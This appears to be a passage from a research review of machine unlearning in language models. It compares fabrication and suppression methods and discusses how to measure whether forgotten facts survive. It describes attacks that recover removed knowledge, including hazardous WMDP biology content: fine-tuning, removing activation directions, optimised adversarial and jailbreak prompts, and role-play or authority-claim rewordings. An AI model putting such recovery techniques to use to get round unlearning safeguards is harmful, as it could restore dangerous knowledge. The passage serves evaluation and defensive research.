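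The DF-MCQ model answered "yes" to 78% of the true answers and to 58% and 66% of the two kinds of false answer. When Sun and colleagues instead used false answers from the method's own training questions, the rate was about 75%. With 23 true questions, the uncertainty range for the 78% is roughly 60% to 90%. The yes-no test therefore gives no clear sign that either unlearned model could distinguish true answers from false ones.

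The evidence for survival comes from the multiple-choice questions, and it is uneven. The WHP+ model's average of 37% covers five pairs of people with very different results:

| Pair | Original (%) | WHP+ (%) | DF-MCQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.75 | 40.58 | 15.94 |
| 2 | 72.50 | 32.50 | 12.50 |
| 3 | 57.35 | 20.59 | 22.06 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 18.18 | 18.18 |
| 5 | 48.72 | 71.79 | 25.64 |

For pairs 3 and 4, WHP+ reduced the model's accuracy to the 20% expected from guessing. For pair 5, it made the model more accurate than the original. Survival alone can't explain this, because unlearning can't preserve knowledge that the original never showed. Perhaps the fabricated training made some wrong options less attractive. Without pair 5, the average falls from 37% to 28%, so the two people in that pair account for about half of the excess over guessing. The rest suggests that some true answers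 survived, though informed guessing may account for part of it.

DF-MCQ's score of 19% is close to guessing, as expected from a method that trains on multiple-choice questions. The score shows that the model no longer prefers the right letter, but it is little evidence of whether a different question could recover the answer. DF-MCQ also lowered multiple-choice accuracy on related subjects from 77% to 63%, a larger drop than WHP+ caused, although it did as well as the original model on open questions about those subjects. Independent replication would help, since Sun and colleagues both proposed the winning method and chose the tests.

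Xu and colleagues provide some independent support. They added a loss that raises entropy at the tokens carrying the answer, then measured how far answers to adversarial questions from RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, overlapped with the truth. The original model scored 74.7. Adding the loss lowered the score from 39.0 to 26.8 with one training algorithm and from 36.2 to 31.5 with another. Their complete method, which also protects related facts, lost part of this gain, scoring 32.5 and 34.0 respectively.

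Whether a flattened distribution counts as real unlearning depends partly on the definition. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", uses "obfuscation" for methods that induce low-confidence or high-entropy answers, and notes that these don't match the answers of a retrained model. By that definition, DF-MCQ is also obfuscation. Sun and colleagues concede that the boundary between obfuscation and unlearning is not sharp. They think fabrication with an unlimited supply of false answers would also remove the knowledge, because dropping the original link would eventually become easier than memorising every alternative.

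### Neurons that work against the true answer

Tests on a model's answers can only hint at what remains in its weights. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, looked inside the model. They asked whether unlearning weakens the neurons that produce a true answer or strengthens others that work against it. By a neuron they mean a single number in the output of one of the model's internal modules. They estimate its influence on the probability of an answer y to a question x as

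$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

where h_i is the neuron's activation. The derivative gives how fast the answer's probability changes as the activation changes, and multiplying by the activation gives a rough estimate of the neuron's contribution. If A_i is positive, the neuron makes the answer more probable. If it is negative, the neuron makes it less probable.

If one neuron contributes +0.50 to "Rantzau" and another contributes −0.10, unlearning could bring the total down to −0.05 by changing only one of them. It could cut the positive contribution to +0.05 or strengthen the negative one to −0.55. The model's answer might look the same either way, but in the second case the original contribution is intact, and anything that disturbs the opposing neuron could bring "Rantzau" back. Yang and colleagues call such opposing neurons *spurious unlearning neurons*.

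To tell the two cases apart, they computed each neuron's influence before and after unlearning. For each question, they took the neuron's strongest positive and strongest negative values across the tokens, then averaged the changes over the forget set. They added up the largest falls in positive influence and, separately, the largest rises in negative influence. The model was Llama 3.2 3B, and the facts came from FaithUn, a benchmark of 664 questions about 200 celebrities. For most methods they tried, negative influence rose much more than positive influence fell. With gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a retain term, the opposing neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the attention mechanism that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

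Hiding the true answer in this way may also leave a trace. Yang and colleagues converted the activations at intermediate layers into word probabilities and checked whether the true answer or a random false one scored higher. In a model without the knowledge, the true answer should score higher about half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, it did so only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. A model can be wrong that consistently only if its weights still contain information about which answer is right, and an attacker could exploit this by choosing the lower-scoring answer.

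### Retraining and the proposed remedy

If opposing neurons hide a fact, further training that disturbs them should bring it back. Yang and colleagues retrained their unlearned models on either a tenth of the forgotten questions or 1,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, then tested them on forgotten questions that were not in the new training data. They counted only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so every method starts at 0%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after retraining.

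| Method | Llama 3.2, forgotten facts | Llama 3.2, general instructions | Qwen 2.5, forgotten facts | Qwen 2.5, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.42 | 16.71 | 52.63 | 63.64 |
| Gradient difference | 48.13 | 33.33 | 27.78 | 23.33 |
| DPO toward a refusal | 31.58 | 15.34 | 47.62 | 36.36 |
| NPO | 18.33 | 18.62 | 23.33 | 18.18 |
| RMU | 52.63 | 14.29 | 42.11 | 23.81 |
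| KLUE | 57.14 | 28.33 | 33.33 | 22.73 |
| SSIUU | 14.81 | 13.33 | 4.76 | 13.04 |

KLUE restricts unlearning to a small set of neurons, and SSIUU is the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose. The questions had three options, so a model that knew nothing and just reshuffled its guesses would get about a third of them right. Only scores well above 33% are good evidence of recovery. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, RMU and KLUE score that high on Llama after retraining on forgotten facts, but NPO doesn't in any column. Retraining on general instructions produced clear recovery only with gradient ascent on Qwen. The samples are also small, since the forget set held about 33 questions and a tenth of it is about three. The scores are the highest from several learning rates, which inflates them somewhat.

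Results on TOFU are harder to explain by guessing, because the model has to write out its answers. Before retraining, overlap with the true answers was below 20 out of 100 for every method, compared with 90 for the original model. Retraining on four questions from a 40-question forget set raised the overlap to 87 for the refusal-trained model and 88 for RMU. Some of this rise could come from relearning the style of the answers, but style alone is unlikely to bring a model so close to the original score.

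SSIUU tries to prevent opposing neurons from forming. It adds a penalty to the gradient difference loss L:

$$L + \lambda \sum_{i \in I^-} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_f} \big(A_i^{t-1} - A_i^{t}\big)^2$$

The set I⁻ contains the parameters that currently have a negative influence on the true answers, and t counts training steps. To save computation, the method calculates influence for individual weights instead of activations. The penalty grows when a negative influence changes from one step to the next, so training has to lower the loss mainly by weakening positive influences. A very small value of the weight λ left the model easy to retrain, and a large one damaged facts it should have kept.

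On FaithUn, SSIUU had the lowest recovery in every column of the table and kept more of the other celebrity facts than any other method. On TOFU it reduced recovery, but overlap still rose from 18 to 32 after retraining on four questions. The true answer also scored higher than a random false one about half the time at intermediate layers, as expected if the knowledge were gone.

The evidence that opposing neurons cause recovery is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Retraining changed the pattern of influences most in gradient ascent, which was easy to reverse (a correlation of 0.73 between influences before and after), less in NPO (0.87) and hardly at all in SSIUU (0.99). But these correlations don't prove causation, and the analysis depends on one way of estimating influence.

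### Is survival peculiar to fabrication?

Yang and colleagues tested suppression, refusal and representation methods, but no fabrication method, so their results don't directly confirm what Sun and colleagues say about fabrication. They do show that a forgotten fact can survive when the unlearning method adds no false answer.

The two accounts may describe similar mechanisms. Raising Berlin's logit lowers Rantzau's probability at the rate

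$$\frac{\partial P(\text{Rantzau})}{\partial z_{\text{Berlin}}} = -P(\text{Rantzau})\,P(\text{Berlin})$$

Here z_Berlin is Berlin's logit. By this formula, a neuron that only promotes Berlin also has a negative influence on Rantzau. So what Sun and colleagues call a new link could show up as a spurious unlearning neuron in the analysis by Yang and colleagues. This is an inference from the mathematics, and confirming it would require measurements on a fabricating model.

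Suppressed answers can also remain readable inside a model. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a separate output layer on the activations at each layer of an unlearned model, using part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. One question, from a benchmark of news articles, asked what year Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, even though NPO's loss contains no false answers. The output layer trained on layer 28, a few layers before the model's own output, gave the correct year, 2005. The added output layer may have learned some of what it needed from the part of the forget set it trained on, so such tests can overstate what the model itself retained.

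Reisizadeh and colleagues also proved that a model's outputs can hide information completely. A model's last step multiplies its internal representation by a matrix W to produce the logits. Suppose that moving the representation in some direction v adds the same amount to every logit:

$$Wv = \lambda \mathbf{1}$$

The probabilities then don't change, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Information stored along v, however much there is, therefore has no effect on the output at that step. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't show that ordinary unlearning produces it.

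Suppression can also leave the true answer available in other wordings. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that NPO lowers the probability of the exact answer but shifts much of it to rephrasings with a similar meaning, so the model's output stays closer to the original than a retrained model's does. Even ordinary fine-tuning can make a model seem to forget things it still knows. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier work in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored lost abilities.

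Fabrication may still preserve more knowledge than some alternatives, because its standard version, WHP+, never penalises the true answer, whereas gradient ascent and NPO do. Sun and colleagues did not test AltPO, a fabrication method that does penalise it. The most direct comparison is in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025), which applied the original *Who's Harry Potter* method and gradient ascent with a retain term to four models, to make them forget either the Harry Potter books or facts about US senators. On the senators, the models still gave factual answers to 30.8% of prompts after fabrication and 20.0% after gradient ascent. The gap was widest for the largest model, Llama 2 13B, whose rate fell from 55.5% to 50.6% with fabrication and to 29.4% with gradient ascent.

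Shah and colleagues also scored how well connected the people and things in each prompt were, based on how often they appear together in the source texts. Before unlearning, the models answered prompts about well-connected subjects correctly more often, with correlations between connectedness and accuracy of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations were weaker but still positive after fabrication, at 0.16 to 0.33, and negative after gradient ascent, at −0.14 to −0.25. They conclude that fabrication overrides the model's answers but leaves the old route to them intact, while gradient ascent damages that route.

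A simpler explanation, that their fabrication method was just weaker, could account for the senator results, since a model that has barely changed will keep its old pattern. It fits the Harry Potter results less well, because there the two methods left similar amounts of knowledge (14.8% and 13.1%) and the correlations still had opposite signs.

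## How vulnerability is measured

Two unlearned models can give the same false answer even though one still ranks the correct answer second and the other ranks it last. How vulnerable a method looks therefore depends on what researchers measure and which model they use for comparison.

### Five measures of one answer

Suppose researchers ask three unlearned models where Wilhelm Wattenbach was born. The true answer is Rantzau. Models A and B have learned to say Berlin, and model C has learned to decline. The probabilities below are made up. In the rows about four options, the question offers only Rantzau, Vienna, Kiel and Geneva, and these towns are assumed to keep the same relative probabilities as in the open question.

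| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Berlin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Probability of Rantzau | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Probability of Vienna, Kiel, Geneva | 0.08, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.16 each | 0.04 each |
| Probability of a refusal | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Answer to the open question | Berlin | Berlin | Refusal |
| Overlap with "Rantzau" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rantzau's share of four options | 60% | 4% | 67% |
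| Entropy over four options (maximum 1.39) | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Margin | −0.51 | −3.22 | −0.92 |

ROUGE-L measures text overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and a reference answer share in the same order. The version that *EvoMU* (2026) uses on TOFU divides the length of this sequence by the length of the reference. All three models score zero, which counts as complete forgetting. The score depends only on the words a model writes, so model A's confident false answer gets the best possible score, even though the model would choose Rantzau if a question left out Berlin.

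When the reference answer is a whole sentence, the overlap score also depends on phrasing. The false answer "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Berlin" shares five of the six words in the true sentence and scores 0.83, while the correct answer "Rantzau, in Holstein" scores 0.17. Unlearning can therefore lower the score just by changing the phrasing. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearned models had largely stopped producing the standard sentence containing the answer. When given the rest of that sentence, they completed it with the forgotten name about 90% of the time.

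The refusal rate shows whether a model says it doesn't know, which distinguishes model C from A and B. It doesn't show whether the model has lost the answer, since Rantzau is still C's second choice. Forced-choice accuracy, the share of multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly, detects that both A and C retain the correct answer. It can miss an answer that the model would give in another format, and it depends on which wrong options the question offers. Entropy over the options doesn't depend on which option is most likely, so A and B have similar entropies, although Rantzau ranks first among the four options in A and last in B.

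The *margin* is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of its strongest rival:

$$m = \log P(\text{true}) - \max_{y \neq \text{true}} \log P(y)$$

A positive margin means that the model would give the true answer, and a margin just below zero means that a small disturbance could bring the true answer back. For fabricating models, it also helps to compute the margin without the false answer they were trained to give. A's margin rises from −0.51 to +1.32 when Berlin is left out, while B's rises only from −3.22 to −2.08. Computing the margin requires access to probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and the result covers only one wording of the question and answer. Asking the same question many times can reveal some of the same information without access to probabilities.

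The closest standard measure is TOFU's truth ratio, which compares the probability a model assigns to a paraphrase of the true answer with the probabilities it assigns to several false ones. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tested how well 20 metrics separated 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it. The truth ratio scored 0.947, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.234 out of 1 for reliability when the researchers briefly retrained unlearned models. Extraction strength, which *EvoMU* computes from the true answer's probability under prompts designed to elicit it, separated the models slightly less well (0.891) but was far more reliable under retraining (0.770).

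Tests of this kind give different results for text overlap. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) built a collection of more than 450 models for its test and rated ROUGE as only moderately reliable. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ranked ROUGE-L second of 13 metrics, but on LLaVA 1.5 7B, which handles images as well as text. Neither result establishes how well overlap works for fabrication methods, because the tests measured whether a metric can distinguish models that trained on some data from models that didn't, not whether it can detect a true answer ranked just below a false one.

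Models that write out their reasoning before they answer need a further check, because the final answer can be false while the reasoning contains the truth. *CiPO* (2026), which trains reasoning models toward counterfactual answers, uses a language model to mark the final answer as correct or incorrect and to rate from 0 to 1 how far the reasoning retains or hints at the forgotten fact. Separate scores, such as Retain Cost and Hallucination Cost, measure harm to other subjects.

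### The share recovered

An attack is any attempt to bring a forgotten fact back, whether by a new kind of question, a crafted prompt or further training. To express its success on a common scale, one can divide the accuracy it regains by the accuracy that unlearning removed:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{attack}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Suppose a model answers 92% of the questions correctly before unlearning, 30% afterwards and 75% under attack. Then R = (0.75 − 0.30)/(0.92 − 0.30) = 0.45/0.62 ≈ 0.73, so the attack has reversed about 73% of the apparent forgetting.

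The share of lost accuracy recovered and the raw gain in accuracy can lead to different conclusions. If a weaker method lowers accuracy only from 0.92 to 0.80 and an attack raises it to 0.90, the gain is just 0.10, but the share recovered is 83%. Such shares are also unstable because the original drop in accuracy is small. With 100 questions, one more correct answer after the attack would raise the share by about 8 percentage points. It is therefore best to report the share along with the accuracies before unlearning, after unlearning and after the attack.

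The formula is valid only if the regained accuracy comes from knowledge that survived unlearning, but the attack may have taught the model something new. This can be checked by applying the same attack to the retrained reference, which has nothing to recover. If the attack in the first example raised the reference's accuracy from 0.28 to 0.60, then 0.32 of the unlearned model's gain of 0.45 could be new learning. Subtracting it leaves 0.13 and lowers the share recovered from 73% to 21%. This correction is approximate because it depends on the two models learning equally fast from the attack.

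*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the training data for an attack contain no direct information about the test questions, but this doesn't rule out new learning. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other TOFU authors rose significantly, although it had never been trained on text about them. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess, so some of the apparent recovery on TOFU may be better guessing.

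An adversarial prompt can also carry the answers itself. Feng and colleagues estimate that a prompt of 100 tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000, can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to specify the answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions. This estimate shows only that the answers would fit in the prompt, and such prompts are usually optimised on just a few questions. Their experiment is more convincing. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the test questions of WMDP until it had memorised them, and then optimised a prompt on that copy. The same prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, although the original model had not undergone unlearning.

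Comparing an unlearned model with the retrained reference also requires testing on phrasings that were not used in training. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), many unlearned models matched the reference on the training phrasings but not on paraphrases. A test on paraphrases rejected 77% to 87% of the models produced by gradient ascent, NPO and a related method because they retained facts they were meant to forget.

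### Accuracy below chance

Model B gives Rantzau, the correct answer, only 4% of the probability among the four options, whereas a model with no information about the question would give it about 25%. By accuracy, B seems to have forgotten more than a model never trained on text about Wattenbach. But B avoids the correct answer so consistently that its least likely option reveals it, as also happened at the intermediate layers that Yang and colleagues examined.

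In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) found such a trace in every unlearned model tested. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3 0.6B, the birthplaces of 108 invented people, each born in one of 12 cities, then made the models forget 48 of these people. The reference was a model that had never learned about those 48. On GPT-2, the reference gave the true city an average log-probability of −9, compared with −33 and −36 for two models unlearned with NPO. A difference of 10 in log-probability is a factor of about 22,000 in probability.

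Some of the drop was general damage. For people no model had learned about, NPO also lowered the log-probability of their assigned cities by 10 to 17. The log-probability of the forgotten people's cities fell by a further 8 to 10 on GPT-2 and 13 to 32 on Qwen3. This comparison requires only output probabilities and a reference model. It does not show whether an attacker without a reference model could find the right city by choosing the least likely of the twelve.

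Accuracy below chance also distorts the share of knowledge recovered. Suppose unlearning lowers accuracy on four-option questions from 0.92 to 0.05, and an attack then scrambles the model so that it guesses at random and scores 0.25. The formula gives a recovery of 23%, even though the attack destroyed the information about the correct answers that the score of 0.05 revealed. When accuracy is below chance, it makes sense to also check how often the option the model rates least likely is correct.

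### Damaged models can look robust

If unlearning ruins a model, attacks recover little because the model can no longer answer questions of any kind. The share recovered is then close to zero, the same result as for perfect unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, try to tell the two apart by measuring how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to its own weights. For a collection of texts C, they calculate for each weight θᵢ

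$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

where L is the model's prediction loss on text x. A large value means that a small change in the weight would strongly affect predictions on those texts. They then compare these values before and after unlearning, writing θ′ for the unlearned weights:

$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(C) = \frac{\lVert F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta)\rVert} \times 100\%$$

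They compute this shift for the forget set, for texts on related subjects that the model should remember, and for general text. A shift on the forget set alone would suggest a focused change, while a large shift on general text suggests widespread damage. This measure shows that the model has changed but not whether it has lost the knowledge.

Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP, then tried to restore the forgotten knowledge in 11 of the resulting models with the same amount of further training. The last column gives the accuracy regained, as a fraction of all questions.

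| Effect of unlearning on the weights | Methods | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.002 to 0.006 |
| Large for the forget set, small for general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.059 to 0.302 |
| Large for general text | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.000 to 0.012 |

The models in the first row regained almost nothing because they had hardly forgotten anything. Those in the last row also regained almost nothing, but because unlearning had badly damaged the models as a whole. Gradient ascent, for example, lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by 55% of its original value and on related harmless subjects by 57%.

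Across the 11 models, the shift on the forget set had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained (p = 0.03). This is weak support for using the shift to predict vulnerability. The three models that had lost nothing had small shifts and regained nothing, which almost guarantees a positive correlation. Without them and the three ruined models, only five remain. Accuracy regained is also measured as a raw gain, which can't be large if the method removed little. Of those five models, DPO had the largest shift on the forget set (7.6%) but had lowered accuracy there by only 9% of its original value.

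Damage to a model can also reverse what other measures appear to show. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) studied models that handle images and text. Across all the models, lower accuracy on the forget set went with a greater distance from the retrained reference, but the relationship reversed when the researchers excluded collapsed models. A failure to follow instructions can also look like forgetting. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), only 40% of the answers from a model unlearned with RMU were in the right format, and accuracy was considerably higher among those than overall. Any test of robustness therefore also needs to check general ability and fluency.

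### When a correct letter is not recovered knowledge

Multiple-choice tests can instead exaggerate recovery. One common scoring method takes the option letter to which the model gives the highest probability, and another uses the answer the model writes or the probability of each answer's full text. Under the same adversarial prompt, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions when they scored letters, but 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. Random guessing among four options would give 25%.

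An independent researcher fine-tuned six unlearned copies of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that teach no biology. The original model had answered 73.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on these questions from 28.1% to 69.5% for the copy unlearned with RMU, recovering 92% of the lost accuracy, and from 26.8% to 49.3% for the copy unlearned with NPO, recovering 48%. Accuracy for the copy unlearned with gradient difference rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also rose from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the training had probably repaired a broken model.

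In a different attack on the same copies, the researcher found the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set prompts, then removed that direction from the unlearned model's activations. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 61% for a variant called ILU-RMU. The researcher then had the models write explanations for questions on which the attack had changed their answer.

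| Explanation | RMU, changed answers | RMU, always correct | ILU-RMU, changed answers | ILU-RMU, always correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the correct answer | 40% | 63% | 47% | 60% |
| Did not support the chosen answer | 23% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Contradictory or incoherent | 37% | 37% | 43% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine, but the rest weren't necessarily lucky guesses. Even when a model had answered correctly both before and after the attack, its explanation supported the answer only 60% to 63% of the time. Because these models explain themselves poorly in general, the forced-choice score probably exaggerates recovery by less than the 40% figure alone would suggest. The samples were small, and a larger study with graders who don't know which answers are which would be more reliable. The clearest sign that the forced-choice score can mislead is the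 NPO copy, which regained 64% of its lost accuracy under the same attack while replying to every prompt with incoherent text.

### Reading a model's activations

Other measures avoid the model's answers altogether and look for traces of the forgotten content in its activations. A common tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used probes to estimate how much information survives unlearning. Let Y indicate whether a text belongs to the forget set, and let B and U be the activations of the original and unlearned models. The information that each model has about Y divides into a part that both have and a part unique to it:

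$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{unique}}^{B} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

$$I(Y;U) = I_{\text{unique}}^{U} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

Goel and colleagues call the shared part residual knowledge. They estimate it by training one probe on each model's final-layer activations and requiring the two probes to agree. The better the agreeing probes predict Y, the more information the models share. On TOFU, residual knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. It was 0.002 bits for the retrained reference, close to the expected zero.

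Across three model families, this measure had correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of fine-tuning attacks and 0.45 to 0.56 with the success of attacks that remove a direction from the activations. An existing test of whether a text was in the training data had lower correlations, 0.39 to 0.51 for fine-tuning attacks and 0.24 to 0.44 for direction-removal attacks. The highest correlation, 0.71, accounts for only about half the variation in attack success. Goel and colleagues also call the figures regression coefficients in one place and correlations in another, which makes them harder to interpret.

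A more basic limitation is that the probe predicts whether a text belongs to the forget set, not the fact it contains. A model could recognise Wattenbach as someone it learned to avoid without retaining Rantzau. The estimate is also a lower bound, so while a high value is a warning, a low one does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone. RMU scored lowest for residual knowledge of any method in the audit, yet it regained 0.27 in accuracy on WMDP in the tests by Ataee and Triantafillou, one of the largest gains. The two results come from different benchmarks, but they make it risky to treat a low score as proof of removal.

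Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, measure how consistently a model represents a subject. For each question they make a second version with the identifying names replaced, run both through the model, and subtract the activations of one from those of the other. What remains should reflect what the name adds:

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i)$$

Here h gives the activations at a chosen layer, qᵢ is the original question and aᵢ the anonymised one. The differences between the two questions' activations should point in similar directions across many questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. Peleg and colleagues call this scatter *activation fragmentation*. For one of their measures, they average the differences within groups of questions and calculate how far apart the average directions are, on a scale from 0 to 2.

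In all ten models tested, fragmentation was lower for Harry Potter, which the models knew, than for TOFU's invented authors, by an average of 1.20 on that scale. Part of the gap may arise because the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while TOFU's concern several separate authors. The Harry Potter questions might therefore point in similar directions even without any difference in knowledge.

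The success of attacks was harder to predict. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, which gave 44 or 45 unlearned models with complete data. More fragmentation was associated with less recovery when the attack put examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51), but with more recovery when the attack used optimised adversarial prompts or steered the activations (0.45 and 0.48). A developer would therefore need to know which attack to expect to judge whether a fragmented model was safe. No measure significantly predicted whether an attacker could tell which texts had been in the training data.

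Even the −0.51 correlation is of limited use, because the attack with examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing from any of the models. The result for adversarial prompts came from a version of the measure that doesn't subtract anonymised questions, so it doesn't support the central idea. Some single layers gave correlations as strong as −0.85 and −0.89, but with only 11 and 15 models. Peleg and colleagues also excluded their runs with *Who's Harry Potter*, the fabrication method, from the correlations, so it isn't clear whether fragmentation predicts recovery of the truth behind a fabricated answer.

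Kaleem checked such measures on models whose contents were known. In some unlearned models, Kaleem froze the lower layers and let NPO change only the upper ones, so the facts in the lower layers must have survived, whatever the model answers. The table shows how well each measure separated unlearned versions of Qwen3 from a reference model that had never learned the facts. A value of 0.5 means no separation, 1 means the unlearned model always scored higher, and 0 means it always scored lower.

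| Measure | Facts certain to survive | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Predictions read from middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy gained by relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the true answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

Ordinary questions failed this check because the models with frozen layers scored almost the same as the reference (0.52 to 0.55), even though they still contained the facts. The internal measures all detected those facts. For RMU, however, the probe found no more than in a model that had never learned the facts, yet relearning brought them back faster than in the original model. NPO showed the same conflict to a lesser degree. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) also found that its reading of the activations fell to the level for unknown facts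 after RMU and NPO, and acknowledges that light fine-tuning can still restore some of the knowledge.

Kaleem suggests that relearning may be fast because the weights remain close to those of the original model, even when a probe can no longer recover the fact from the activations. The models were very small and each fact was a single token, so the exact values may not apply to larger models. Still, a probe at chance level doesn't show that a fact is gone. To find out whether further training would restore it, a developer has to try that training on both the unlearned model and a reference model.

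## Recovering forgotten content by asking questions

When a developer offers a model only through a chat window, an attacker can ask it questions but can't inspect its weights or probabilities. The attacker can reword a question, repeat it many times, or ask about related facts to reach the forgotten one. Most tests of such attacks cover suppression and representation methods, but a few include models trained to give false answers.

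### The released Harry Potter model

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran eight kinds of test on the Harry Potter model that Eldan and Russinovich released. The model is old and small by current standards, but few later studies have tested a fabrication method so directly.

The evaluation started from the original familiarity score, which is based on GPT-4's grades for completed prompts. The unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original model's score. Eldan and Russinovich had reported a score of only 0.007, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

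Jailbreak prompts raised this score modestly, as did putting the opening lines of the first book, or a summary, before the prompt. Further training on excerpts from the books brought it close to the original model's score. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian lowered both models' scores, and the original did so badly that little can be concluded from this test. The unlearned model scored below the original in every test, so by this measure the unlearning had clearly worked but was incomplete.

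Trivia questions about the books, written by GPT-4 in short-answer and two-option formats, gave a different result. The unlearned model did better than the original on the short-answer questions, and the gap between the models on the two-option questions was much smaller than on familiarity. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the familiarity score favours this unlearning method. To score well, a model has to write names and terms from the books, which the method trains it to replace, so a model can score badly on familiarity and still answer questions about the books.

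They also trained linear probes on each model's activations to pick out the correct option. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate for the unlearned model as for the original.

Another test compared the unlearned model with the original model instructed to behave as if it didn't know Harry Potter. The instruction lowered the original model's familiarity score, but not as far as the unlearned model's. Fine-tuning therefore changed how the model continued a story more than the instruction did, while leaving its trivia answers largely intact.

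The two-option questions are weak evidence by themselves, since blind guessing gets half of them right. The short-answer questions are harder to guess, and a model that had lost the books should not match the original on them. The unlearned model probably did better than the original because of noise in the questions or the grading. The result agrees with the multiple-choice tests by Sun and colleagues, who used a different fabrication method. It doesn't show how well AltPO works, since AltPO also penalises the true answer.

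### Rewording the question

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, used reworded questions to test four unlearning methods. They taught Llama 3.2 3B about TOFU's invented authors, then used each method to make it forget two of them. AltPO is a fabrication method, and RMU is a representation method. The other two, NPO and SimNPO, are suppression methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original version.

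The 40 questions about the forgotten authors each appeared in eight families of rewording, including role-play, claims of special authority, hypotheticals and texts for the model to complete. One language model wrote the questions and revised those that failed. Another graded each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the truth it revealed, and any grade above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
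|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality on ordinary questions | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| Average leak rate (%) | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Family with the lowest leak rate (%) | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Family with the highest leak rate (%) | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Points below the untreated model (87.5%) | 14.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

By this count, unlearning had protected very little, and the fabrication method was no safer than the two suppression methods. But there are several reasons to doubt the size of the leak rates. Even the family of nearly direct questions had rates of 77.5% to 82.5%, so clever wording can't be the main cause. Either the models had hardly forgotten the facts, or the grader counted too many answers as leaks.

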